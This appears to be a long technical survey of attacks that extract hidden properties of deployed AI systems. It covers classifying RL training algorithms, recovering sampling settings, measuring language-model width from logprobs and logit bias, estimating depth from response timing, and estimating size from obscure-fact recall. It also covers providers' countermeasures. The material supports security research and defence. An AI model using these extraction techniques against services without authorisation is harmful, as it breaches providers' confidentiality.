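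On Cart-Pole, accuracy ranged from 54% for ACER to 95% for DQN and 99% for PPO. Chen and colleagues think DQN is easy to recognize because it is the only one of the five algorithms that isn't an actor-critic method. That can't be the whole explanation, since PPO is an actor-critic method and was even easier to recognize. Accuracy was higher on Pong, which they attribute to the game having more possible actions.

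These figures have a weakness. Chen and colleagues split the sequences into training and test sets at random, so nearly every agent in the test set also had sequences in the training set. The classifier could have learned to recognize individual agents. But they also trained new Cart-Pole agents with altered settings and gave those to the same classifier:

| Change to the new agents | Average accuracy |
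|---|---|
| Learning rate 50% higher | 79.0% |
| Learning rate 20% lower | 78.4% |
| Twice as many training steps | 80.0% |
| One more layer in the network | 71.6% |

The small drop suggests that the classifier mostly recognized algorithms. The extra layer reduced accuracy the most, from 99% to 65% for PPO. All the original agents used the default settings of one software library, OpenAI Baselines, so agents from other software might be harder to identify. As with the optimizers of image classifiers, the attacker can only choose from a fixed list.

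### What the algorithm's name adds to a copy

Chen and colleagues made the copy with generative adversarial imitation learning. This method trains one network to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's, and rewards the copy when that network classifies its behaviour as the target's. The copy therefore learns by reinforcement learning too, and the attacker has to choose an algorithm for it.

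Chen and colleagues tested this on Cart-Pole with PPO and DQN targets, repeating the process 30 times. Copies often reached the target's score when trained with the same algorithm, but rarely when trained with a different one. They plot these results but don't state success rates. In another demonstration, a PPO copy of a PPO agent matched the agent's score in the second round of imitation, but a PPO copy of an ACER agent never matched its target's score.

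The successful copies also behaved like their targets. For PPO, the copy and the target had very similar action probabilities in 97% of situations. A new agent trained with the same algorithm but without imitation behaved quite differently, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to reproduce the target's behavior without observing it.

Identifying the algorithm probably saves an attacker less work than these results suggest. An attacker with five candidates could try imitation with each and keep the copy that matches the target's score. Chen and colleagues estimate that one round of imitation takes about as many resources as training an agent, and that a couple of rounds are usually enough with the right algorithm. Trying all five might therefore take about ten rounds, whereas the classifier required at least 250 trained agents. Because a classifier for Pong can't be used for Cart-Pole, training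 one is worthwhile only for someone who wants to copy many agents in the same environment.

Someone who can train 250 good agents also has little need to steal another for its performance. A copy is more useful for attacking the target or for hiding a theft. In Pong, adversarial inputs transferred better when the attacker made them on an agent trained with the target's algorithm. On Cart-Pole, Chen and colleagues copied agents that carried a watermark, which owners add by training an agent to respond in particular ways to five artificial situations. The copies scored as well as the originals in normal play but did not reproduce the watermark, presumably because those situations never came up during the copying.

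### How sampling settings change word frequencies

The rule by which a text generator picks each token from the model's probabilities is its decoding method. Three settings commonly control the choice:

- **Temperature** divides the logits by a number τ before the model converts them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely, and a temperature above 1 evens out the differences.
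- **Top-k** keeps only the k most likely tokens.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

After top-k or top-p removes tokens, the generator scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. All three settings act after training, so they can't be used to infer how the model learned.

Suppose a model has five possible words to complete "Tomorrow will be". The table shows how often each would appear under different settings.

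| Word | Base probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k of 3, or top-p of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 40% | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| cloudy | 30% | 31.6% | 35.3% |
| rainy | 15% | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| windy | 10% | 3.5% | 0% |
| snowy | 5% | 0.9% | 0% |

Temperature changes the ratios between words. "Sunny" and "windy" have base probabilities in the ratio 4:1, but at a temperature of 0.5 they appear in the ratio 16:1. An outsider who knows the first ratio and observes the second can calculate

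τ = ln(base ratio) / ln(observed ratio) = ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5

This is the formula in Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*. It still works if the generator also uses top-k or top-p, because these don't change the ratios between the probabilities of the words they keep. In the last column, the ratio of "sunny" to "cloudy" is still 4:3.

Top-k and top-p can be detected because they keep less likely words from appearing in the output. With this prompt, a top-k of 3 and a top-p of 0.8 give identical results, so the outsider needs a second prompt to tell them apart. If the second prompt has ten equally likely answers, a top-k of 3 still allows three of them, but a top-p of 0.8 allows eight.

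The outsider can find k by counting the different words that appear. To find p, Naseh and colleagues divide a word's base probability by its observed frequency. For "sunny", this gives 0.40/0.471 = 0.85, the total base probability of the three words kept. The true p is 0.8, but any value above 0.70 and up to 0.85 would keep the same three words. Other prompts can narrow the range.

### Counting words

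In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) identify both top-k and top-p settings by counting. For example, ChatGPT returned only 14 of the 20 possible numbers when they repeatedly asked it to roll a twenty-sided die.

To estimate k, they asked for random nouns and random adverbs until both prompts had produced the same number of different words and every word had appeared at least twice, with a limit of 3,200 samples per prompt. To estimate p, they used sentences that end in a month or a date in March. For each prompt, they counted the different answers and added up the base probabilities of that many of the most likely ones, then averaged the two results.

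They tested each method on 100 simulated systems per model, with k between 1 and 500 or p between 0 and 1. The base probabilities for estimating p came from the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Model | k exactly right | k within 5 | p within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 28% | 76% | 93% |
| GPT-2 XL | 44% | 80% | 82% |
| BLOOM-3B | 0% | 71% | 77% |
| Pythia-2.7B | 22% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | not tested | not tested | 23% |

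Ippolito and colleagues also report average errors in k of 0.9 to 2.3, but these can't be average distances from the true value. For GPT-2 XL, 20% of the estimates missed by at least six, which alone would make the average distance at least 1.2, not the reported 0.9. Perhaps estimates that were too high cancelled out ones that were too low. Most of the large errors occurred at values of k above 300, which few applications use.

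Estimates of p depend heavily on having the right base probabilities. When the base probabilities came from GPT-3 Davinci itself, the share of good estimates rose from 23% to 51% for Davinci but fell to 7% or 8% for the other four models.

That makes the paper's estimate for ChatGPT, a top-p of 0.81, hard to trust. Ippolito and colleagues took base probabilities from whichever of five GPT-3 versions most resembled ChatGPT, and the four prompts gave values from 0.74 to 0.86. They acknowledge they couldn't check the result. ChatGPT might also have avoided some numbers on the die for reasons unrelated to top-p. In the weather example, "snowy" is so rare at a temperature of 0.5 that an outsider drawing 100 samples would have a 41% chance of never seeing it.

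### Using the probabilities themselves

Naseh and colleagues got more precise results by using base probabilities from the target model. They ran GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo with settings they chose, then tried to recover those settings. On average, their estimates of temperature and top-p were within about 0.01 of the true values for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and within 0.02 for GPT-Neo. When GPT-2 used top-k and top-p together, the estimates of k were off by up to 5 and those of p by up to 0.03.

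About 10,000 queries were enough for a good estimate of temperature, and 5,000 were enough for top-p. Finding k by counting took from 700 queries when k was 30 to 8,000 when k was 100. At a temperature of 0.8, finding a k of 100 took 20,000 queries because the least likely allowed words appeared less often.

Naseh and colleagues estimate that the whole attack takes 400,000 queries of five tokens each in the worst case, when a service combines top-k and top-p. At the prices of the time, that cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40, depending on which of the four GPT-3 models the service used.

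The attacker needs the base probabilities of at least the two most likely tokens to estimate temperature or top-p, but not to find k. Some services returned such probabilities, which can also reveal a model's width. If a service doesn't return them but uses a public model, the attacker can get them by running that model. A hidden instruction added to each query changes the probabilities, but Naseh and colleagues found that the effect is small if the query is long and on the same subject as the instruction. With a long story as the query, their estimates of top-p were still within 0.025 of the true value. Fine-tuning is a bigger obstacle, because the public model's probabilities may no longer match those of the service's model.

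They also tested a defence in which the service randomly replaces about one generated token in ten with another likely one. With this defence, the attack estimated a true temperature of 0.8 as 0.92 and a true top-p of 0.8 as 0.90. But the replacements also made the text up to 9% less predictable by a standard measure, a noticeable drawback for a defence that protects one or two settings.

### What the settings are worth

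To show what an attacker could save, Naseh and colleagues imagine a company that compares nine combinations of decoding method and setting. The company generates 100 paragraphs with each combination and pays each of 20 people $3.50 per paragraph to rate them, which costs $63,000 in total. An attacker could steal the winning combination for $40.

But a competitor could find good settings for much less. With three raters per paragraph instead of 20, the same comparison would cost $9,450, and testing a few common values informally would cost almost nothing. The stolen settings are also most useful to a competitor with the same model and a similar task. They may be worth more to people who want to detect machine-written text, since Ippolito and colleagues note that knowing the decoding method makes detection easier.

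### What providers reveal now

Several providers have stopped letting users choose these settings on their newer models. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* has sample code that sets all three for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google now lists them as deprecated, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them. Google says only that the defaults depend on the model, without disclosing the values.

Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, AWS's documentation, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature, 0.99 as the only permitted top-p, and top-k as unavailable, so an attacker can read the values there.

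OpenAI's policy on sampling settings depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. An error message quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 1 as the only supported temperature. GPT-5.2 accepts other temperatures and top-p values when reasoning is off, according to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. OpenAI says users can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to different models, reports that OpenAI rejects requests that set the model's temperature.

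Reasoning also makes the frequencies harder to interpret, because the model may reason differently each time it receives the same prompt. Suppose its reasoning leads to a 90% probability of answering "yes" in half of the runs and a 10% probability in the other half. The outsider sees "yes" half the time. Lowering the temperature of the final answer to 0.5 changes the two probabilities to 98.8% and 1.2%, but "yes" still appears half the time.

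Statistical watermarks could distort the frequencies further, because they often work by slightly favouring certain words. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* states that all text from the model carries such a watermark.

The attack is now most practical against companies that run open-weight models but keep their sampling settings secret. An attacker who recognizes the model can download it and calculate its base probabilities exactly, as long as the company hasn't fine-tuned it and the attacker can reproduce the full prompt.

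## Measuring the width of a language model from its token probabilities

The token probabilities that help an outsider recover a generator's temperature can also reveal the model's width, or hidden dimension. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently showed this and measured the widths of closed OpenAI models. Unlike kennen and DREAM, this method doesn't need a collection of similar models, because the outsider only has to count the independent directions in the logits.

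### Why some logits determine all the others

To produce its logits, a language model multiplies a hidden vector of h numbers, where h is the width, by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, an open model, computes 32,000 logits from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1). Three prompts produce these logits:

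| Hidden vector | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (2,1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The third row of logits is one third of the sum of the first two. Every further prompt would also give some combination of the first two rows, because hidden vectors of length 2 have only two independent directions. Someone who saw only the logits could keep adding prompts, notice that the number of independent rows stops growing at two, and conclude that the width is 2. In general, the number of independent rows, called the rank, can't exceed h, and it equals h if the hidden vectors and W both use all h dimensions.

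Services return log probabilities (logprobs) rather than logits. For any one prompt, the two differ by the same constant for every token. Subtracting each row's average removes that constant. In the example, this leaves the rows (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25), (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The third row is still one third of the sum of the first two.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore use singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors spreads in each of several perpendicular directions, from widest to narrowest. For the table above, they are 5.74, 1.73 and 0. If an error changed the 2 in the last row to 2.01, they would be 5.75, 1.73 and 0.005. The third value would be about 330 times smaller than the second, while the second would be only about three times smaller than the first. The width is the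 number of values before the largest drop, which here is two.

To measure a width of h, the outsider needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each of slightly more than h prompts. Including the rest of the vocabulary would not change the measured width.

### Results on open and closed models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open models whose widths they could check:

| Model | True width | Measured width |
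|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The method's only large error was on GPT-2 Small. Carlini and colleagues found that the model's hidden vectors spread in only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision. At higher precision they spread in all 768, but so slightly in about a dozen that rounding had hidden those directions. The method therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be smaller than the width its developers chose.

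The outsider can use the same data to tell which kind of normalization a model applies to its hidden vectors. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a learned constant that restores it. RMSNorm, the main alternative, skips the subtraction. If the outsider subtracts the average answer from every answer, the constant cancels and the measured width drops by one, but only if the model uses LayerNorm. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on open models and then detected LayerNorm in two OpenAI models.

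With OpenAI's permission, they measured five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The paper's headline figure of under $200 for gpt-3.5 is for the instruct version, and the chat version cost four times as much. The team also recovered the whole matrix W of ada and babbage, up to a change of basis, for $4 and $12 respectively.

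Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty answers would add false dimensions. About 500 faulty answers would explain the difference.

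The guess may be right, but the argument for it is fairly weak. LLaMA models have widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, only two of which are powers of two, and OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without assuming that any answers were faulty. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) later used 4,650 as an upper limit instead. That limit assumes the model has no dimensions too faint to detect, but GPT-2 Small has some.

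### How a word-steering setting exposed the logits

OpenAI's service returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, and five numbers per prompt can't reveal more than five dimensions. But customers could also encourage or suppress particular words by setting a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the service added to a chosen token's logit before calculating the probabilities. A large enough bias would bring any token into the top five.

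In the earlier weather model, "sunny" has a probability of 40% and "snowy" 5%. Suppose the service shows only the two most likely words. Adding a bias of 3 to "snowy" multiplies its weight by e³, about 20. After rescaling, the service reports 51.4% for "snowy" and 20.5% for "sunny". The difference between their logarithms is 0.92, and subtracting the bias leaves −2.08, the logarithm of 1/8. "Snowy" was therefore one eighth as likely as "sunny" before the bias, although the service never showed its original probability.

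With five visible tokens, the outsider can use one for comparison and measure four others in each query. Collecting all the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Measuring the width takes fewer queries per prompt because it requires logits for only a few thousand tokens.

When Finlayson and colleagues repeated a query, the answers varied slightly, possibly because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. They left two tokens without a bias in every query. The gap between those tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the biases given to other tokens, so they could use it to tell which answers came from the same version of the output.

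Hiding the probabilities would not have stopped the method. In the weather example, "snowy" becomes the most likely word once its bias exceeds 2.08, so someone who sees only the top word can search for that threshold. Carlini and colleagues' best technique of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when they could see five logprobs.

### What Google and OpenAI changed

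Carlini and colleagues notified the companies they knew to be vulnerable in December 2023. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited queries that combined logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this method.

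At OpenAI, the logit bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer changes the reported logprobs, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. A user in the thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dates the change to about March 4 and adds that the service could now return 20 logprobs instead of five. Twenty logprobs are still far too few to count thousands of dimensions this way, but researchers have since found other ways to estimate a model's size.

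The change also affected customers who had no interest in the model's width. Suppose a researcher wants the probability a model assigns to each answer, A to E, to a multiple-choice question. Before the change, a large bias on those five letters made them all appear in the results, so their relative probabilities were easy to read. Now a letter appears only if it is already among the most likely tokens. According to a reply to a puzzled developer in *Logit_bias not working as expected*, the old figures are unavailable because researchers could use them to determine model parameters. OpenAI still lets customers use the bias to steer the output of some models.

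Carlini and colleagues discuss other defences. A provider could replace the bias with a list of forbidden words, add noise to the logits, or build models with an extra non-linear step near the end. It could also make a model's width appear larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, adding faint random dimensions to the last layer so that its width appeared to be 1,024. An outsider who measures a model's width can't rule out that the provider has inflated it this way.

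Noise may protect W better than it protects the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) added increasing amounts of noise to a simulated model with a width of 64. The largest drop in the singular values came after the 64th even when the noise was about as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Real models may be easier to protect, because a little noise would hide faint dimensions like those of GPT-2 Small.

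The logprobs that services still returned after the change could reveal smaller details. Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of a model's logits in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Suppose a format allows only multiples of 0.25, and a service returns logprobs of −1.1, −1.85 and −2.6. Adding 0.1 to each gives −1, −1.75 and −2.5, which all fit the format. With 20 logprobs, such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

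### Looking below the last layer

The rank argument works because the last step is a matrix multiplication. A single non-linear step breaks it, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the next layer. Existing attacks on ReLU networks don't help much because they require arbitrary numerical inputs and very precise outputs, whereas language models accept only tokens. Language models are also far larger than any network those attacks have recovered.

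The final normalization provides some additional information. It scales every hidden vector to about the same length, which places the vectors on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. An outsider who found the ellipsoid's exact shape would know W up to a rotation, which leaves less ambiguity than an arbitrary change of basis. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and a width of 64.

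Doing the same for a large model is impractical with known methods. The number of answers required grows with the square of the width, and each answer also takes more queries. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. They roughly extrapolate that fitting the ellipsoid of a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They suggest that providers could use this difficulty to identify their models' outputs, since logprobs that lie on a model's secret ellipsoid are strong evidence that the model produced them.

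Khilar tried to learn about the layer before W in another simulated model. Its inputs varied in only eight dimensions, and a layer of 32 non-linear units transformed them into hidden vectors of length 64. The singular values indicated a width of 40, but small groups of neighbouring hidden vectors varied in only seven or eight directions. Similarly, a circle takes two dimensions to draw, but any short piece of it is almost a straight line. The difference between the overall and local counts can reveal a bottleneck that the singular values alone miss.

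Most of that layer's weights, however, were impossible to recover because they had no effect on the outputs. Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix without changing any output, because the inputs never used the corresponding directions. That share, 87.5%, follows from the choice of eight input dimensions out of 64, so it is weak evidence about real models. In a second, more general example, adding two units that cancel each other out increased the layer from 32 units to 34 without changing any output, so the outputs alone aren't enough to determine how many units such a layer has.

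Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, obtained a more positive result for attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They studied a model with a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights, and allowed the outsider to send any vectors as inputs. In the simplest case, each input is one number and the model has two parameters, v and w:

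1. The outsider sends the single number 1. With nothing else to attend to, the model returns v, say 2.
2. The outsider sends the pair (2, 1). The model gives the first number a weight of α = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and returns v × (2α + 1 − α), or 2 + 2α.
3. If the answer is 3.2, α must be 0.6, so w = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

For inputs with d dimensions, the same idea recovers all the parameters with about d² queries. But real language models accept only tokens, have many layers and usually have many attention heads per layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that even two single layers with several heads each can have different parameters but identical outputs, so queries can't identify the parameters without further assumptions.

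### What the width is worth

A competitor can roughly estimate a model's size from its width. An ordinary transformer layer has roughly 12h² parameters, or about 200 million at a width of 4,096, so a model with 32 such layers would have about 6.4 billion. This is close to the seven billion that Finlayson and colleagues suggest for gpt-3.5-turbo, based on other models with the same width. The estimate also depends on the number of layers, which the rank doesn't reveal. It could be far too low for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token.

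Even so, a competitor could learn something by comparing gpt-3.5-turbo with the largest GPT-3 model, which had a width of 12,288 and 175 billion parameters. If gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of at most 4,650 and ordinary layers, each layer had at most about a seventh as many parameters. The competitor could infer that OpenAI was probably serving the model much more cheaply than its commonly assumed size would suggest, and take that into account when setting prices.

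The width is much less useful for building a better model. It doesn't show what data the developers used, how they trained the model or why they chose that width. A competitor can also copy the widths of open models for free. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not improve a competitor's own model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, though they think it might help with later attacks.

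The set of logits a model can produce may be more useful than the width itself. In the example with four tokens, C is always A plus B and D is always A minus B, so anyone who knows this can measure two logits and calculate the other two. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this shortcut reduces the queries for a full set of probabilities from 20,000 to 800. Training a copy on those probabilities or reconstructing a hidden prompt from them would then take fewer queries. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same relationship to compress a model's probabilities to h numbers without losing information.

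Customers could also use these relationships to check what a provider is selling. Finlayson and colleagues compared versions of the small open model Pythia-70M saved at different points in its training, and they could identify from a single set of logits which version had produced it. If a service's logits change but still satisfy the old relationships, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the relationships change, W has changed, which suggests a more thorough update or a different model. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommended that providers leave the interface as it was, but OpenAI and Google had restricted it before their paper came out.

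## Estimating the depth and size of language models through restricted interfaces

When OpenAI and Google restricted logit bias in 2024, they blocked the cheap way to measure a model's width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack that estimates width, depth (the number of layers) and number of parameters without logit bias. It uses only the response time and the logprob of each token the model produces. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates only the number of parameters, from text alone, by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall.

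### Waiting for the same tokens to appear

To measure the width, an outsider needs a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each token and a logprob in every cell. Logit bias let the outsider choose which cells to fill. In NightVision, the outsider sends each prompt repeatedly and records the logprob of whichever token comes out. With the weather model from earlier, "sunny" would usually appear within a few tries, while "snowy", at 5%, would take 20 tries on average.

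Ordinary prompts are unsuitable because a few tokens get nearly all the probability. Ellis and colleagues therefore use prompts of five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, after which no next token is highly probable. They also raise the temperature to 2, which evens out the probabilities without changing the number of independent directions.

Even so, the method needs an enormous number of samples. Suppose a model has 100,000 equally likely tokens and the outsider sends each of 20,000 prompts a million times. The chance that a given token never appears for a given prompt is about 1 in 22,000, so about 40% of the tokens will appear at least once for every prompt. With half a million samples per prompt, that chance rises to about 1 in 150, and almost certainly no token will appear for every prompt.

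Real probabilities are less even than this, which leaves gaps in the table. Ellis and colleagues repeatedly delete the row or column with the largest share of gaps until no gaps are left. The remaining table must still have more rows, and more columns, than the model's width.

With logit bias, the singular values dropped sharply at the model's width. In NightVision's tables they decline gradually, so the method estimates the width by taking the point where the curve bends most and rounding up to a multiple of 128.

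### From response time to depth

Before a language model can answer, it has to process the prompt. In each layer, attention compares the tokens of the prompt with one another, so for long prompts the work grows with the square of the length. The time until the first token is then roughly

time ≈ β × depth × length² × width + α

where β and α depend mainly on the hardware and software. The outsider estimates both from open models with known depths and widths, then times the target on prompts of different lengths.

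Suppose an open model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and doubling a long prompt adds 2.4 seconds to its response time. If the same change adds 3 seconds for a target of the same width on the same hardware, the target has about 32 × 3/2.4 = 40 layers. But if the outsider wrongly assumed the target's width was 3,072, the estimate would be 53 layers.

The number of parameters follows from depth and width. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B as defaults, the formula in NightVision comes to about

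parameters = 13 × depth × width² + 2 × vocabulary size × width

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. If an outsider took the width to be 3,072, the estimated depth would rise to 43 and the formula would give 6.1 billion. The overestimated depth would partly offset the underestimated width, leaving the parameter count about 25% too low.

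### Results on 32 open models

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The table shows average errors relative to the true values. The second row comes from tests that supplied the true width, and the last row comes from running the whole attack with a budget of about 800 billion tokens.

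| Test | Width | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width only, all 32 models | 23% | – | – |
| True width supplied, models above 3 billion parameters | – | about 53% | about 53% |
| Whole attack, larger models | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% |

Oddly, the depth estimates have a smaller average error when using the estimated width than when using the true width. The two averages may cover different models, or errors in the width and the timing may have partly cancelled each other out.

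The width estimates clearly contain information. Always guessing 2,048, the most common width in the test, would be exactly right for 11 models but wrong by 41% on average. The depth estimates are less impressive. Nearly all the tested models with at least three billion parameters have between 28 and 48 layers, so always guessing 32 for them would be wrong by only about 17% on average. The timing method could still be useful for models whose depths vary more, but this test doesn't show that.

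Most of the large errors in width came from stopping the sampling too soon. For Llama 3.1 8B, a million samples per prompt were not enough, and the method searched for the width between 1,655 and 3,077, although the true width was 4,096. The average error for mixture-of-experts models was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to each token using only a few of the sub-networks, but a simpler explanation is that none of these models was wider than 2,048. No model in the test was wider than 4,096, a third of the width of the largest GPT-3 model.

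Timing worked poorly for models below three billion parameters, where errors in depth and parameter count were often over 100%, because attention over the prompt no longer takes up most of the response time. It also needed a separate calibration for the Qwen 3.5 models, because some of their layers use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square. An outsider might not know whether a closed model uses such layers.

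### NightVision on a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues ran the open models on their own GPUs and did not measure any closed commercial model. For the timing tests, they sent one request at a time, whereas a commercial server handles many customers' requests together, on hardware the outsider can't see. The errors were about the same when the reference models and the targets ran on different types of GPU, but correcting for the change of hardware requires several other models on the target's platform.

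Measuring the width typically took 4 × 10¹¹ tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues paid at most $800 per width when they could use logit bias. The largest runs involved 20 billion queries, which would take almost eight months at 1,000 queries per second. The timing part needs only ten million tokens, which would cost $10.

Some newer models have a fixed temperature and reasoning that can't be switched off, which makes the attack even harder. At a temperature of 1, rare tokens would take longer to appear. Ellis and colleagues switched off reasoning where possible so that each token came directly from the prompt.

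The width and depth of a mixture-of-experts model don't determine how many experts it has. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the formula above gives 3.2 billion parameters even with the correct width and depth, but the model has 30.5 billion in total, of which it uses 3.4 billion for each token. Ellis and colleagues take a model's actual proportions from a list when they have them, but no such list exists for a closed model.

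### Counting obscure facts

A model can't compute the year a town was founded the way it can compute 17 × 23, so it has to store the year. A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits. According to earlier studies that Li cites, language models can store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per parameter, so each founding year takes about two to five parameters' worth of storage. The number of such facts a model can recall therefore gives a lower bound on its number of parameters.

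Nobody can count everything a model knows, so Li asks 1,400 sample questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty. One question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the fifth asks when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in the hardest asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. Most of the difficult questions come from the database Wikidata or ask about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing capability. For example, a question is in the fourth tier if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't.

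Li then calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. In the revised version of July 2026, which drops 89 ambiguous questions, the average score over the seven tiers fits

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

with an R² of 0.910, meaning that size explains 91% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Solving the equation for the number of parameters gives 4.7 trillion.

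The estimated size doubles with every 4.8 percentage points of score, so small differences in score change the estimate a lot. To test the calibration, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. A Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters was estimated at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. The 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

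The calibration would soon go out of date if newer models stored more facts per parameter. Li found no clear sign of this in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month, so they would be a poor measure of size.

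For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41), as expected if the facts are spread across all the experts. The test can therefore detect the parameters that NightVision's formula misses.

### Estimates for closed models

The table shows some of Li's estimates as 90% bands.

| Model | Score | Parameters |
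|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Even these wide bands are probably too narrow for the largest models, because Li had very few open models with a trillion or more parameters to calibrate on.

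Refusals lower the estimates because Li counts "I don't know" as a failure to answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which by the formula would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier and its predecessor only 15%, so most of the gap probably reflects how Anthropic trained the models to handle uncertainty. Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. The estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic made it smaller than Opus 4.5, which Li estimated at 892 billion.

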